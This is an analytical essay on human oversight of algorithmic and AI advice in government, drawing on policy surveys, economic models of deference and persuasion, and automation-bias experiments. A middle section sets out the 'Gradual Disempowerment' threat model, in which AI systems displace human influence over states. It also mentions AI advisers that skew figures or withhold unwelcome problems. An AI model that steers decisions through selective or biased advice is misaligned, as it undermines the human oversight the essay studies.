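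In 2026, an Indian parliamentary committee recommended that a government-wide AI framework keep final decisions with "designated human officers" and require proper records of AI-assisted actions, according to the Deccan Herald. This is a recommendation, not a law, and the Australian text only tells agencies what to consider. Naming an officer makes clear whom to ask about a decision but doesn't give that officer more time to make it.

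### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. They include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk tools for criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasised:

| Principle | Documents |
| --- | --- |
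| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 |

He found the documents through his own searches, so the counts do not represent the world's laws as a whole, but they show how much legislation followed the wording of Article 22. All 20 documents in the largest group are laws or bills, and if they are read literally, a token signature could be enough to get around them.

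His first objection is that these policies assume an ability that people mostly lack. In the experiments and field studies he cites, people judged algorithmic advice poorly and often made worse decisions by overriding it. He adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which can be harder than predicting from scratch.

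Green found that none of the policies calling for "meaningful" oversight defined it precisely, though they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. The ICO's draft is more specific, but it does not address his larger complaint that nobody has shown that people who meet such conditions make better decisions.

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can advertise a system as more objective than its staff, then answer critics who point out errors by saying that the staff have the final say. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision while calling it a mere "second opinion". Green argues that if officials trust a tool only because someone will correct it often, they should improve the tool or stop using it.

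He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it. A city that wanted to use a score to help decide who gets emergency housing, for example, would first have to explain why an algorithm belongs in that decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the system was. Other uses would be harder to justify the more the decision calls for individual judgment and the less thoroughly the algorithm has been validated.

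The city would also have to show that oversight works. It would test the score first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with housing officers. It would go ahead only if the officers made better decisions with the score and could do the checking expected of them. It would also need a plan for monitoring them afterwards. It would then publish the test results and the plan, and wait for approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

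This would replace an assumption with a test, which seems clearly right for high-stakes decisions. But the burden is uneven, because the city would not have to prove that its housing officers decide well without the score. If they decide badly, a long approval process would prolong the harm. Testing would also be a recurring expense, since a vendor's update could change the system's errors and how easy they are to spot.

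### What a named decider still provides

Defenders of human decision makers can accept much of Green's evidence and still want a person to be responsible for the decision, because catching errors is only one reason to have a human decide. If an officer refuses someone emergency housing, the applicant can ask for reasons, an appeal body can examine them, and the officer's superiors can discipline her if she ignored the rules. Voters can remove the politicians who run the department. None of this requires the officer to be better than the algorithm at predicting who will become homeless.

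A community that authorises certain people to make decisions about its members may also reasonably object, on grounds of legitimacy, if those people hand the decisions to a machine, even an accurate one. An elected council has a legitimacy that a forecasting system lacks, even when the budget it votes for is mediocre.

The accountability argument works only if the person had some control. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system, and that someone must have the power to suspend the system. An appeal also achieves less if the AI wrote the officer's reasons, because the appeal body would then be examining the AI's advice instead of the officer's judgment.

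Without that control, a named decider may just be a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this and explained it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

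Green describes a case in Detroit that partly fits. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

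The fit is only partial because the investigators had some control. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. A closer fit would be a benefits officer who has three minutes per case, cannot see the data behind a score and needs a supervisor's signature to override it. Disciplining her would do little to prevent the next mistake and would leave her managers with less reason to change the three-minute limit.

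### The person the decision is about

Debates about oversight usually focus on whether a judge, doctor, caseworker or recruiter exercises sound judgment. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that it also matters whether the person subject to that judgment can understand, question and reshape the decision.

A decision maker can pass the freedom and tracking tests even if the person affected doesn't know what the options were. Suppose a job centre uses an AI system to sort unemployed people by their chance of finding work and recommend a course for each. A conscientious adviser might read every file, correct the system's mistakes and send a former cook on a warehouse course because it offers the best odds of finding work. The adviser has passed both tests, but the cook, who wanted to train as a nurse, may never have learned that nursing was an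 option, let alone why the system ranked it low.

A right of appeal would only partly solve this. Ji points out that remedies usually begin after someone has set the goal, so they help a person get a better result under the system's criteria but not dispute the criteria. If the cook showed that the system had misread her work history, she would get a more accurate ranking of the same courses. Ji also wants institutions to acknowledge the alternatives that a failed recommendation closed off and to repair the loss. For the cook, that might mean a funded place on the nursing course if the warehouse job disappeared.

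Ji's argument is philosophical and does not establish how often AI advice narrows people's choices in this way. Human advisers also steer people towards courses with good placement figures. But the argument does reveal an awkward feature of the UK rules, which is that the Article 22C rights to information, to make representations and to contest a decision apply only when no human was meaningfully involved. If the job centre's adviser considers the cook's file properly, the cook does not have those rights and has to rely on whatever rights other laws give her.

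## Models of how an adviser without power can decide

An official who signs recommendations unread may be careless, or may have worked out that reading them is not worth the time. Economists have studied the second possibility with formal models, mostly with human advisers in mind. The decision makers in these models are rational and free to reject advice, so automation bias cannot be the reason if advice still determines most of their decisions.

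### Deferring for good reasons

Aghion and Tirole model a superior with formal authority and a subordinate who proposes projects. The superior could be a minister and the subordinate an AI adviser. Suppose the minister is choosing a hospital site from several that look alike to her. At least one is so bad that picking at random would be worse than building nothing. The best site would give her a benefit of B.

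The minister can study the sites herself, and she finds the best one with a probability E that rises with her effort. Aghion and Tirole assume only that each further increase in E takes more effort than the last. A simple formula for effort that fits this assumption is cE²/2, where a higher c means that checking is harder. The adviser has the facts with probability e, and the site it recommends gives the minister, on average, a share a of B. If a were 1, its recommendation would always be as good for her as her own best choice.

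If the minister learns the facts, she picks the best site whatever the adviser recommends. If she doesn't but the adviser does, she follows the recommendation, because a share of B is better than nothing. If neither knows, she builds nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eaB − cE²/2

Learning the facts gains her B, but she gives up the aeB that she could have expected from advice anyway. She should keep studying until the difference no longer covers the cost of a little more effort, which gives:

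E = (1 − ae)B/c

Advice settles the decision when the decision maker does not know the facts and the adviser does, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The table compares a mediocre adviser with a very good one, with B = c = 1 and a = 0.9.

| | Adviser knows the facts half the time (e = 0.5) | Adviser knows them 95% of the time (e = 0.95) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minister learns the facts (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
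| Advice settles the decision | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| Nobody knows, so she builds nothing | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Minister's payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |

With the better adviser, the minister loses real authority over most of her decisions and is much better off. Without any adviser she would get only 0.50, because she would study until she was certain and the effort would use up half the benefit. (Aghion and Tirole rule out complete certainty by making the last bit of it infinitely costly, which the simpler formula does not.)

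One part of their argument doesn't apply very well to AI. Their subordinate works harder when the superior checks less, because his proposals are more likely to be accepted, so a superior who gives up some control gets more initiative in return. An AI system doesn't need this incentive, so the minister gains only time by checking it less.

### When the adviser is worse than it looks

Suppose a is really 0.3 but the minister still believes it is 0.9, perhaps because a vendor's update changed how the system weighs land prices against travel times. At e = 0.95 she studies as little as before, and her payoff falls to 0.38, which is less than she would get with no adviser.

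The harm comes from her mistaken belief about a. If she had known that a was 0.3, she would have raised E to 0.715 and received 0.54 even with the bad adviser, slightly more than she could get alone.

With B and c set to 1, her loss from the mistake is e² × (believed a − true a)²/2. The same mistake loses her 0.045 when the adviser knows the facts half the time and 0.16 when it knows them 95 per cent of the time, so misplaced trust does more damage when the adviser is better informed. However often the adviser knows the facts, she is worse off than with no adviser whenever the true a is less than half of what she believes, which here means below 0.45.

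Too much distrust is less dangerous than too much trust. A minister who believes that a is 0.3 when it is really 0.9 also loses 0.16 compared with the best she could do, but she still gets 0.70. Under-relying on a good adviser wastes effort, but in this model it never leaves her worse off than she would be with no adviser.

The minister could discover her mistake if she made enough decisions, counted her disagreements with the adviser, and didn't get her facts from the adviser's own data. Aghion and Tirole also consider a version in which a is the chance that both parties prefer the same project. In that version, she expects to disagree with 10 per cent of the recommendations she checks but actually disagrees with 70 per cent. Out of 100 recommendations, she would learn the facts in 14 or 15 cases and reject about ten, which is plenty of evidence. A benefits officer could collect that much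 evidence within days, but a minister may choose only two or three hospital sites in her career.

### Overload, urgency and shared responsibility

A minister usually has several decisions to make. If five such decisions compete for the same time and the adviser knows the facts 95 per cent of the time, the minister's chance of learning the facts about any one of them falls from 14.5 to 2.9 per cent, and advice settles 92 per cent of them. Gans (2017), in the slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a similar case in which human judgment gets worse the more situations it has to cover, and calls the result "real machine authority".

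Urgency has a similar effect. In another of Aghion and Tirole's extensions, studying a proposal delays it, so study is less worthwhile the sooner the opportunity expires. If the superior trusts the subordinate enough, she should approve the proposal without studying it. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve the annual report.

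Adding decision makers can make it less likely that any of them spots a problem. If five ministers share the benefit of a good decision equally, but each bears the full effort of their own checking, each has an incentive to leave the work to the others. With the mediocre adviser, the five together learn the facts only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for one minister who gets the whole benefit. This result depends on how the effort rises as checking becomes more thorough. Aghion and Tirole show that a group can do better than an individual if a little checking is easy and thorough checking is very hard.

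Even a minister who has learned nothing can still use her right to refuse. Say one of the sites is on a flood plain, and the adviser has survey data that would prove which. She can refuse to sign until she sees proof that the recommended site is not the one on the flood plain. This rules out the worst site, though she still won't know which is best. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility in a footnote and limit it to information that the superior can verify, so a fluent assurance that the site is dry would not be enough.

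These models also suggest ways to detect who has real authority, such as finding out whom people lobby. If construction firms stopped lobbying the minister and started lobbying the team that configures the AI adviser, that would be good evidence that the minister no longer made the decisions in practice.

### Advisers with aims of their own

So far the minister has either followed the adviser's recommendation or ignored it. She could also discount it, as people do when a car dealer recommends the expensive model. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows how much an adviser can convey to someone who discounts his advice. The adviser in the model knows the truth, has somewhat different aims from the decision maker, and can send any message. In equilibrium he reveals only the range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information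 Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

In a simple example, a council has to decide how much extra money home care needs, and any amount from zero to €10 million is equally likely. The adviser knows the true figure, and everyone knows that he would like home care to receive €1 million more than it needs. If the council believed exact figures, he would add €1 million to the true one. The council would then subtract €1 million, he would add €2 million, and soon the council could learn nothing from exact figures.

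He can still credibly say whether the need is below or above €3 million. The council then pays €1.5 million or €6.5 million, the middle of each range. If the need is exactly €3 million, he would like €4 million, which is €2.5 million away from both payments, so he is indifferent between them. He prefers the smaller payment if the need is lower and the larger one if it is higher, so he tells the truth in both cases. If he wanted only €200,000 more than the true need, he could distinguish as many as five ranges. If he wanted €2.5 million more, the council would learn nothing from him.

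In this example, the council's budget is less accurate because it keeps the final say. Its two possible payments miss the true need by €1.45 million on average, whereas an adviser who set the sum himself would always miss by €1 million. Deimen and Szalay (2017) find that keeping the final say can still be worthwhile when the expert chooses what to learn. An expert with the power to decide studies what matters to him. If he can only advise and expects the decision maker to discount self-serving information, he may study questions that are equally useful to both of them. When he does, taking his advice is better than letting him decide.

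That is a respectable argument for advisory-only AI, but to discount the bias properly, the council has to know its direction and size. An AI adviser's training or configuration can push its figures upwards even if it doesn't want anything in the way a department head wants a larger budget. If councillors believe the system is neutral, they will add the extra million to the budget every year.

### Steering with honest evidence

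Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) find in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an interested party can get much of what he wants even when he cannot lie. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result.

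Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, even though she understands how the test works and why the prosecutor chose it.

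She gains nothing from this, because she decides 70 cases correctly (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without a trial.

Whoever designs an AI adviser's analysis has the prosecutor's role. An office that wanted more roads built could choose which risks the system looks for and how serious a risk must be before it appears in the summary. Ministers who judged the reports rationally and were free to refuse could still approve far more roads than they would with full information, even though every report was accurate and an audit would find no false statements.

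A stricter standard of proof would help. If the judge could bind herself in advance to convict only when she was 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor's best test would flag the 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones, and she would decide about 97 cases correctly. The standard would be hard to keep, because convicting would seem the better choice when a defendant was 60 per cent likely to be guilty. A cabinet could make its own standard of evidence easier to keep by publishing it before commissioning the analysis.

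The result does not depend entirely on the example's simplifying assumptions. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can still gain when the judge is much more averse to wrongful convictions, provided he does not underestimate her aversion. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants, not how many are guilty. This is closer to the position of an AI developer who has a government's past decisions but not the reasoning behind them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the requirement of honest reporting, so readers cannot tell whether an official report is genuine or a message the leader chose to replace it.

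### When someone else bears the cost

In the hospital example, the minister who saves effort is also affected by the result, but officials usually decide for other people. A caseworker who checks less saves time, while a claimant suffers most of the harm from a mistake.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this situation. An organisation has an official and an AI system and chooses which of them has the final say. The AI identifies the organisation's best option with probability q, without effort. The official has to work to learn about the options, and when she succeeds, she picks her own favourite, which may differ from the organisation's.

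Suppose a decision maker has the final say, and her favourite option is worth 0.9 to the organisation while the best option is worth 1. She would be just as content with the AI's choice as with her own. In a simple version of the model, she would certainly learn about the options if there were no AI, and the organisation would get 0.90. With an AI that finds the best option half the time, her chance of learning about them drops to 50 per cent. The organisation then gets 0.70 on average, of which 0.45 comes from her own choices and 0.25 from the AI's. It would be better off without the AI unless the AI found the best option more than 90 per cent of the time.

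The official is being sensible when she checks less, because she can fall back on a decent AI and doesn't count what the organisation loses. She would generally put in even less effort if the AI had the final say, since it could then overrule whatever she had learned. This is a reason to keep the AI as an adviser when her knowledge is valuable. Athey and colleagues would instead give the AI the authority if it is reliable enough and her aims are far enough from the organisation's.

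They also conclude that an organisation may prefer a worse AI when human effort responds strongly to the AI's quality. It might deliberately use a less reliable system, or an "antagonistic" one that recommends options the official dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid relying on it. A public body could hardly defend this to a claimant whose case was decided on a bad recommendation that nobody had checked. Their model also leaves out ways to motivate people other than allocating authority. Paying officials to check recommendations, or giving them time to do so, might achieve as much without making the advice worse.

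### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar concern to whole societies, though it argues in words rather than equations. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content.

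If AI took over most of that work, governments would have less reason to serve their citizens, and citizens would find it harder to make them do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to the people they do not tax. Elections could continue, and politicians could still formally decide while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

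No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A company that insists on careful human checking may lose business to one that does not, and states may face the same pressure from rival states. Changes in one area can also make others worse. For example, companies that profit from AI could use the money to lobby for rules that favour more of it. Attempted remedies could also add to the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they become more dependent on it at a time when it needs their taxes less. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss of influence could become irreversible and might even lead to human extinction.

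Critics dispute several of these steps. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since human decision makers are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. Its author also asks why societies could not deal with the problems as they emerged, and guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

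In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by campaigning against the process. He thought it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power. Another commenter suggested that people could simply ask their AI advisers what was going to happen and how to prevent it, but then proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wiser. For example, if a president prefers not to hear about a problem, an AI adviser that respects this preference may not mention it.

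Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse, and that society slides towards disaster without much opposition. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend may branch or reverse. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people still have to decide to walk through.

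Opposition seems likely where the losses are visible, as when a factory replaces its workers. Opposition to a cabinet's loss of real authority is harder to organise, because the ministers, votes and signatures look the same as before. Opponents would need evidence that advice was determining the decisions, and governments rarely publish any.

In the hospital example, if a is really 0.9 and the minister knows it, giving up most of her real authority raises her payoff to 0.87, much as defenders of handing decisions to aligned AI would predict. The risk is that a falls without her noticing, or that checking becomes harder. Suppose years of deference have left her staff so out of practice that c has doubled. If she then discovers that a is only 0.3, she can still respond, but her best payoff is 0.41 instead of the 0.54 possible before c doubled. Experiments and field studies are needed to measure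 how far skills decline when people rely on AI advisers.

### What the conclusions depend on

To defer rationally, the decision maker needs a good estimate of *a*. Aghion and Tirole assume that the superior knows it. That assumption is plausible for a colleague of twenty years but much less so for a system that the vendor updates every few months.

They also assume that following the subordinate never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. Real advice can be harmful, and its average value may not show this. If 19 of 20 recommendations bring the full benefit and the other causes an equally large loss, the average value is 0.9, the same as in the example. Following all of them would still be better on average than doing nothing. But a minister who did so would sooner or later approve the harmful one, so she has good reason to use her limited checking time on decisions where a mistake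 would be disastrous or permanent.

The minister's own knowledge must also be independent of the system that advises her. When her staff take their figures from the system that wrote the recommendation, their checks will tend to confirm it, and E will be lower than she thinks.

The results on biased advice assume instead that somebody's aims shape what the decision maker learns. If nobody has biased the system and its training has not done so by accident, any mistakes it makes won't consistently favour anyone.

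None of these models establishes how much real people check, but they explain why an institution cannot assume it is safe just because its decision makers are sensible. With the better adviser, more than four fifths of the minister's benefit comes from recommendations she has not verified. This serves her well at a = 0.9, but because she checks so little, she may take a long time to notice if a changes.

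## Experiments with scores and recommendations

The minister in Aghion and Tirole's model checks exactly as much as is worth her while. Experimenters have measured how much real people check. In the simplest experiments, each participant sees a warning, a percentage or a short recommendation and has seconds or minutes to decide.

### Warnings in a flight simulator

The classic evidence on commission and omission errors comes from an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended which button to press. The experimenters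 told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always correct.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. In her account for NASA, Skitka reports the average number of correct responses. (The figure of about 6 in the table follows from the others by subtraction.)

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
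| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them.

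The aid still helped overall, because students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on roughly one event in five. This count treats all events as equally important, but in a real cockpit, missing one engine fire could matter more than answering many radio calls promptly.

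The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain their errors. On average, they guessed that it was about 82 per cent reliable, but it announced 94 per cent of events and gave the right instruction 94 per cent of the time. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges tended to make more errors of both kinds. So if a public body surveys its staff and finds them sceptical about an AI adviser, it can't conclude that they are checking the advice.

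In a follow-up with 144 students, two-person crews made about as many errors as people flying alone. Ordering students to verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems at the same time, but councillors also have other demands on their attention, so the result for two-person crews is discouraging for a council that relies on having many members to spot a bad forecast.

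Even experienced professional pilots acted on a false automated warning. During simulated flights, a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that there were five other indicators of a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

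### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Skitka's students could have caught every error by checking their instruments, but someone predicting a stranger's behavior has nothing as reliable to check against. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green, the critic of human oversight policies, and Chen asked 554 people in the United States to estimate the risk that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants, and 304 randomly chosen participants also saw a risk score from a statistical model similar to those used in American courts.

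Participants earned more money for better predictions. For each defendant, they received a number of points equal to:

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. A prediction of 50 per cent earns 0.75 points either way, while a confident prediction earns close to 1 if right and close to 0 if wrong. Green and Chen also counted false positives, which were predictions above 50 per cent for defendants who kept to the terms.

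| | People alone | People with the score | Score alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average points | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positives | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score improved people's predictions, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 24 per cent of those who saw the score beat it over their 25 cases. Participants could not tell how well they were doing, since those who were more confident performed slightly worse. Their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their cases.

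Participants did poorly on the tracking test (whether people depart from advice when it is wrong), but the task gave them little chance to do well. The profiles contained the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. Participants therefore had almost no useful information that the model lacked, and copying the score was close to the best available strategy. They mostly had hunches to go on, while a judge who has heard from the defendant's employer might have a good reason to depart from the score.

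The departures also differed by race. When the score was higher than the risk that unaided participants predicted, it moved predictions 68 per cent of the way towards it for black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups. This looks like selective adherence, although the experiment did not record what each person believed before seeing the score. Participants also tended to raise the risk above the score for defendants with more prior convictions. The model had already counted those convictions, so participants were in effect counting them twice, and black defendants had more on average.

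Later that year, Green and Chen reported a larger experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with 1,156 people on the pretrial task and 732 on a task about loan defaults. They tested five ways of presenting the score on each task, making ten combinations. In one combination, the loan task with an explanation of the score, people relied on the score more when it was more accurate. In three they relied on it less when it was more accurate, and in the other six there was no clear relationship.

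That finding is a little harsher than it sounds. If a model gives someone a 30 per cent risk of arrest and the police arrest him, the model scores badly on that case, even though its estimate may have been right. Even an excellent judge of algorithms could not have known which 30 per cent forecasts would score badly.

Some participants learned the outcome after every prediction. On the pretrial task, they matched the score 43 per cent of the time on their first prediction but only 26 per cent of the time, on average, over the next 39. Many began to predict risks close to 0 or 100 per cent, as though a good forecaster should know what each defendant will do. They got almost none of the benefit that the score brought to other participants. An agency that wants its staff to learn from experience might do better to tell them what happened to 100 people with the same score.

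### Two standards for judging the combination

In the first pretrial experiment, people with the score averaged 0.786 points, 0.030 more than people alone and 0.021 less than the score alone. The first difference is relevant to a court that has no score and is considering buying one. The second is an estimate of how much accuracy the court loses by leaving the prediction to a person.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared human-AI combinations with the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, using over 300 effect sizes from more than 100 experiments. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If results follow a bell curve, the average combination does better than about 41 per cent of results from the stronger party alone.

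A combination can fail this standard and still be much better than what an institution had before. Suppose officials get 70 per cent of cases right, an AI system gets 90 per cent, and officials advised by the system get 85 per cent. The combination is less accurate than the AI alone, but 15 more people in every hundred receive the right decision than when officials decide alone. Institutions that cannot legally or politically let the AI decide alone do not have the option of 90 per cent accuracy.

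The average includes both gains and losses. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations gained where humans outperformed the AI and lost where the AI outperformed humans. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad. An expert using a weak system can accept its occasional good suggestions and ignore the rest, while a novice who overrides a strong system will mostly be rejecting good advice. If so, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for a human check as systems improve, unless the human has information the system lacks.

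### What a score does to the decision itself

A prediction is only part of most public decisions. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 40 per cent still has to decide whether that justifies keeping him in jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether a score changes this decision as well as the estimate of risk. Their 2,140 participants, again members of the public, made decisions about pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements.

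Green and Chen looked at how often people detained a defendant, or rejected a borrower, at a given level of perceived risk. Just comparing decisions with and without a score would not have shown why the decisions changed. People who detain more defendants after seeing scores may have revised their estimates of the risk, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk.

The score improved people's predictions on both tasks, but it also changed the weight they gave to risk. On the loan task, they became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. On the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9 per cent.

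In a programme that would otherwise have lent €100 million, the loan result would mean €8.3 million less for applicants, though nobody had voted for a cut. Officials would still be free to lend more, and auditors would find that their predictions had improved. But the officials' control would have weakened on the agenda test (whether people still set the question), because risk would count for more, and need for less, in a decision about balancing the two.

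The experiment cannot show that the change was a mistake, because people without a score may have given too little weight to defaults that taxpayers would have to cover. Green and Chen object mainly to how such a change would come about, since a legislature that wanted a stricter loan programme could debate one openly.

### Civil servants, judges and cadets

All of these participants except the pilots were students or members of the public. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments, the last of which had 1,345 civil servants as participants. Participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about those teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

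Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, and the civil servants' answers supported this. But "automation bias" has a narrower meaning here than in Skitka's work. Her experiment compared people who had an aid with people who had none, so it measured how the advice affected their vigilance. A comparison between two advisers measures only whether people defer more to the machine. If participants followed both advisers equally but too readily, the comparison would show no difference.

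An institution would not reduce over-reliance by replacing an AI adviser with a human consultant if people defer to both equally. The stronger reasons to worry about AI advice might then be its volume and the number of offices that get it from the same system.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background to test for selective adherence. People were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype, such as a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform badly. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. An agency that adopts an algorithm because it ignores ethnicity might still get biased decisions if its staff are more likely to follow the predictions that fit a stereotype.

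The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because officials are more careful than the public or because of the timing. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. After months of reading about the scandal, officials had unusually good reason to be wary of a prediction about someone from a minority. Repeating the experiment when no such scandal is in the news would help show whether their caution lasts.

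Green and Chen describe a similar experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. As in the experiment with teachers, the advice did not affect everyone equally, although here the judges may just have revised their estimates of the risk.

The newest evidence on people training for public service comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

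Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians. They paid more attention to whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" than to whether it was human, switching 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still being tested. The civilians' answers hardly varied with either factor. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets calibrate their trust in such systems better and suggest that military education may be the reason.

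Two details of the experiment make that conclusion less secure. Cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in the practice round, while civilians managed 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are usually right have less reason to change their answers, so the cadets' steadiness may reflect skill at recognising aircraft more than any understanding of AI. The experimenters also set the accuracy of the advice independently of how they described the adviser. It was sensible for a cadet to trust an adviser described as well tested, but the description did not help him identify which recommendations were wrong. Officials who rely on a vendor's description of its system could trust the system too much for the same reason.

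### Too much trust and too little

The flight simulator experiment is a standard example of over-reliance, but researchers have also often found the opposite, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. According to Green and Chen, people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than another person's. The results can be as serious as those of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

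Studies disagree partly because researchers set them up differently. Skitka's students had flight simulator instruments that were always right, so anyone who followed a wrong instruction from the aid was relying on it too much. Green and Chen's participants had no better source than the score, so most departures from it counted as relying on it too little. Yet they still gave the score more weight than their own judgment, moving their predictions 61 per cent of the way towards it on average. The same deference would have seemed excessive in Skitka's simulator.

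*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, and that the type of task and the degree of automation help to predict whether over-reliance or under-reliance will dominate. In the flight simulator, the aid monitored the gauges continuously while the students' hands and eyes were busy with the joystick, so they had little effort to spare for checking.

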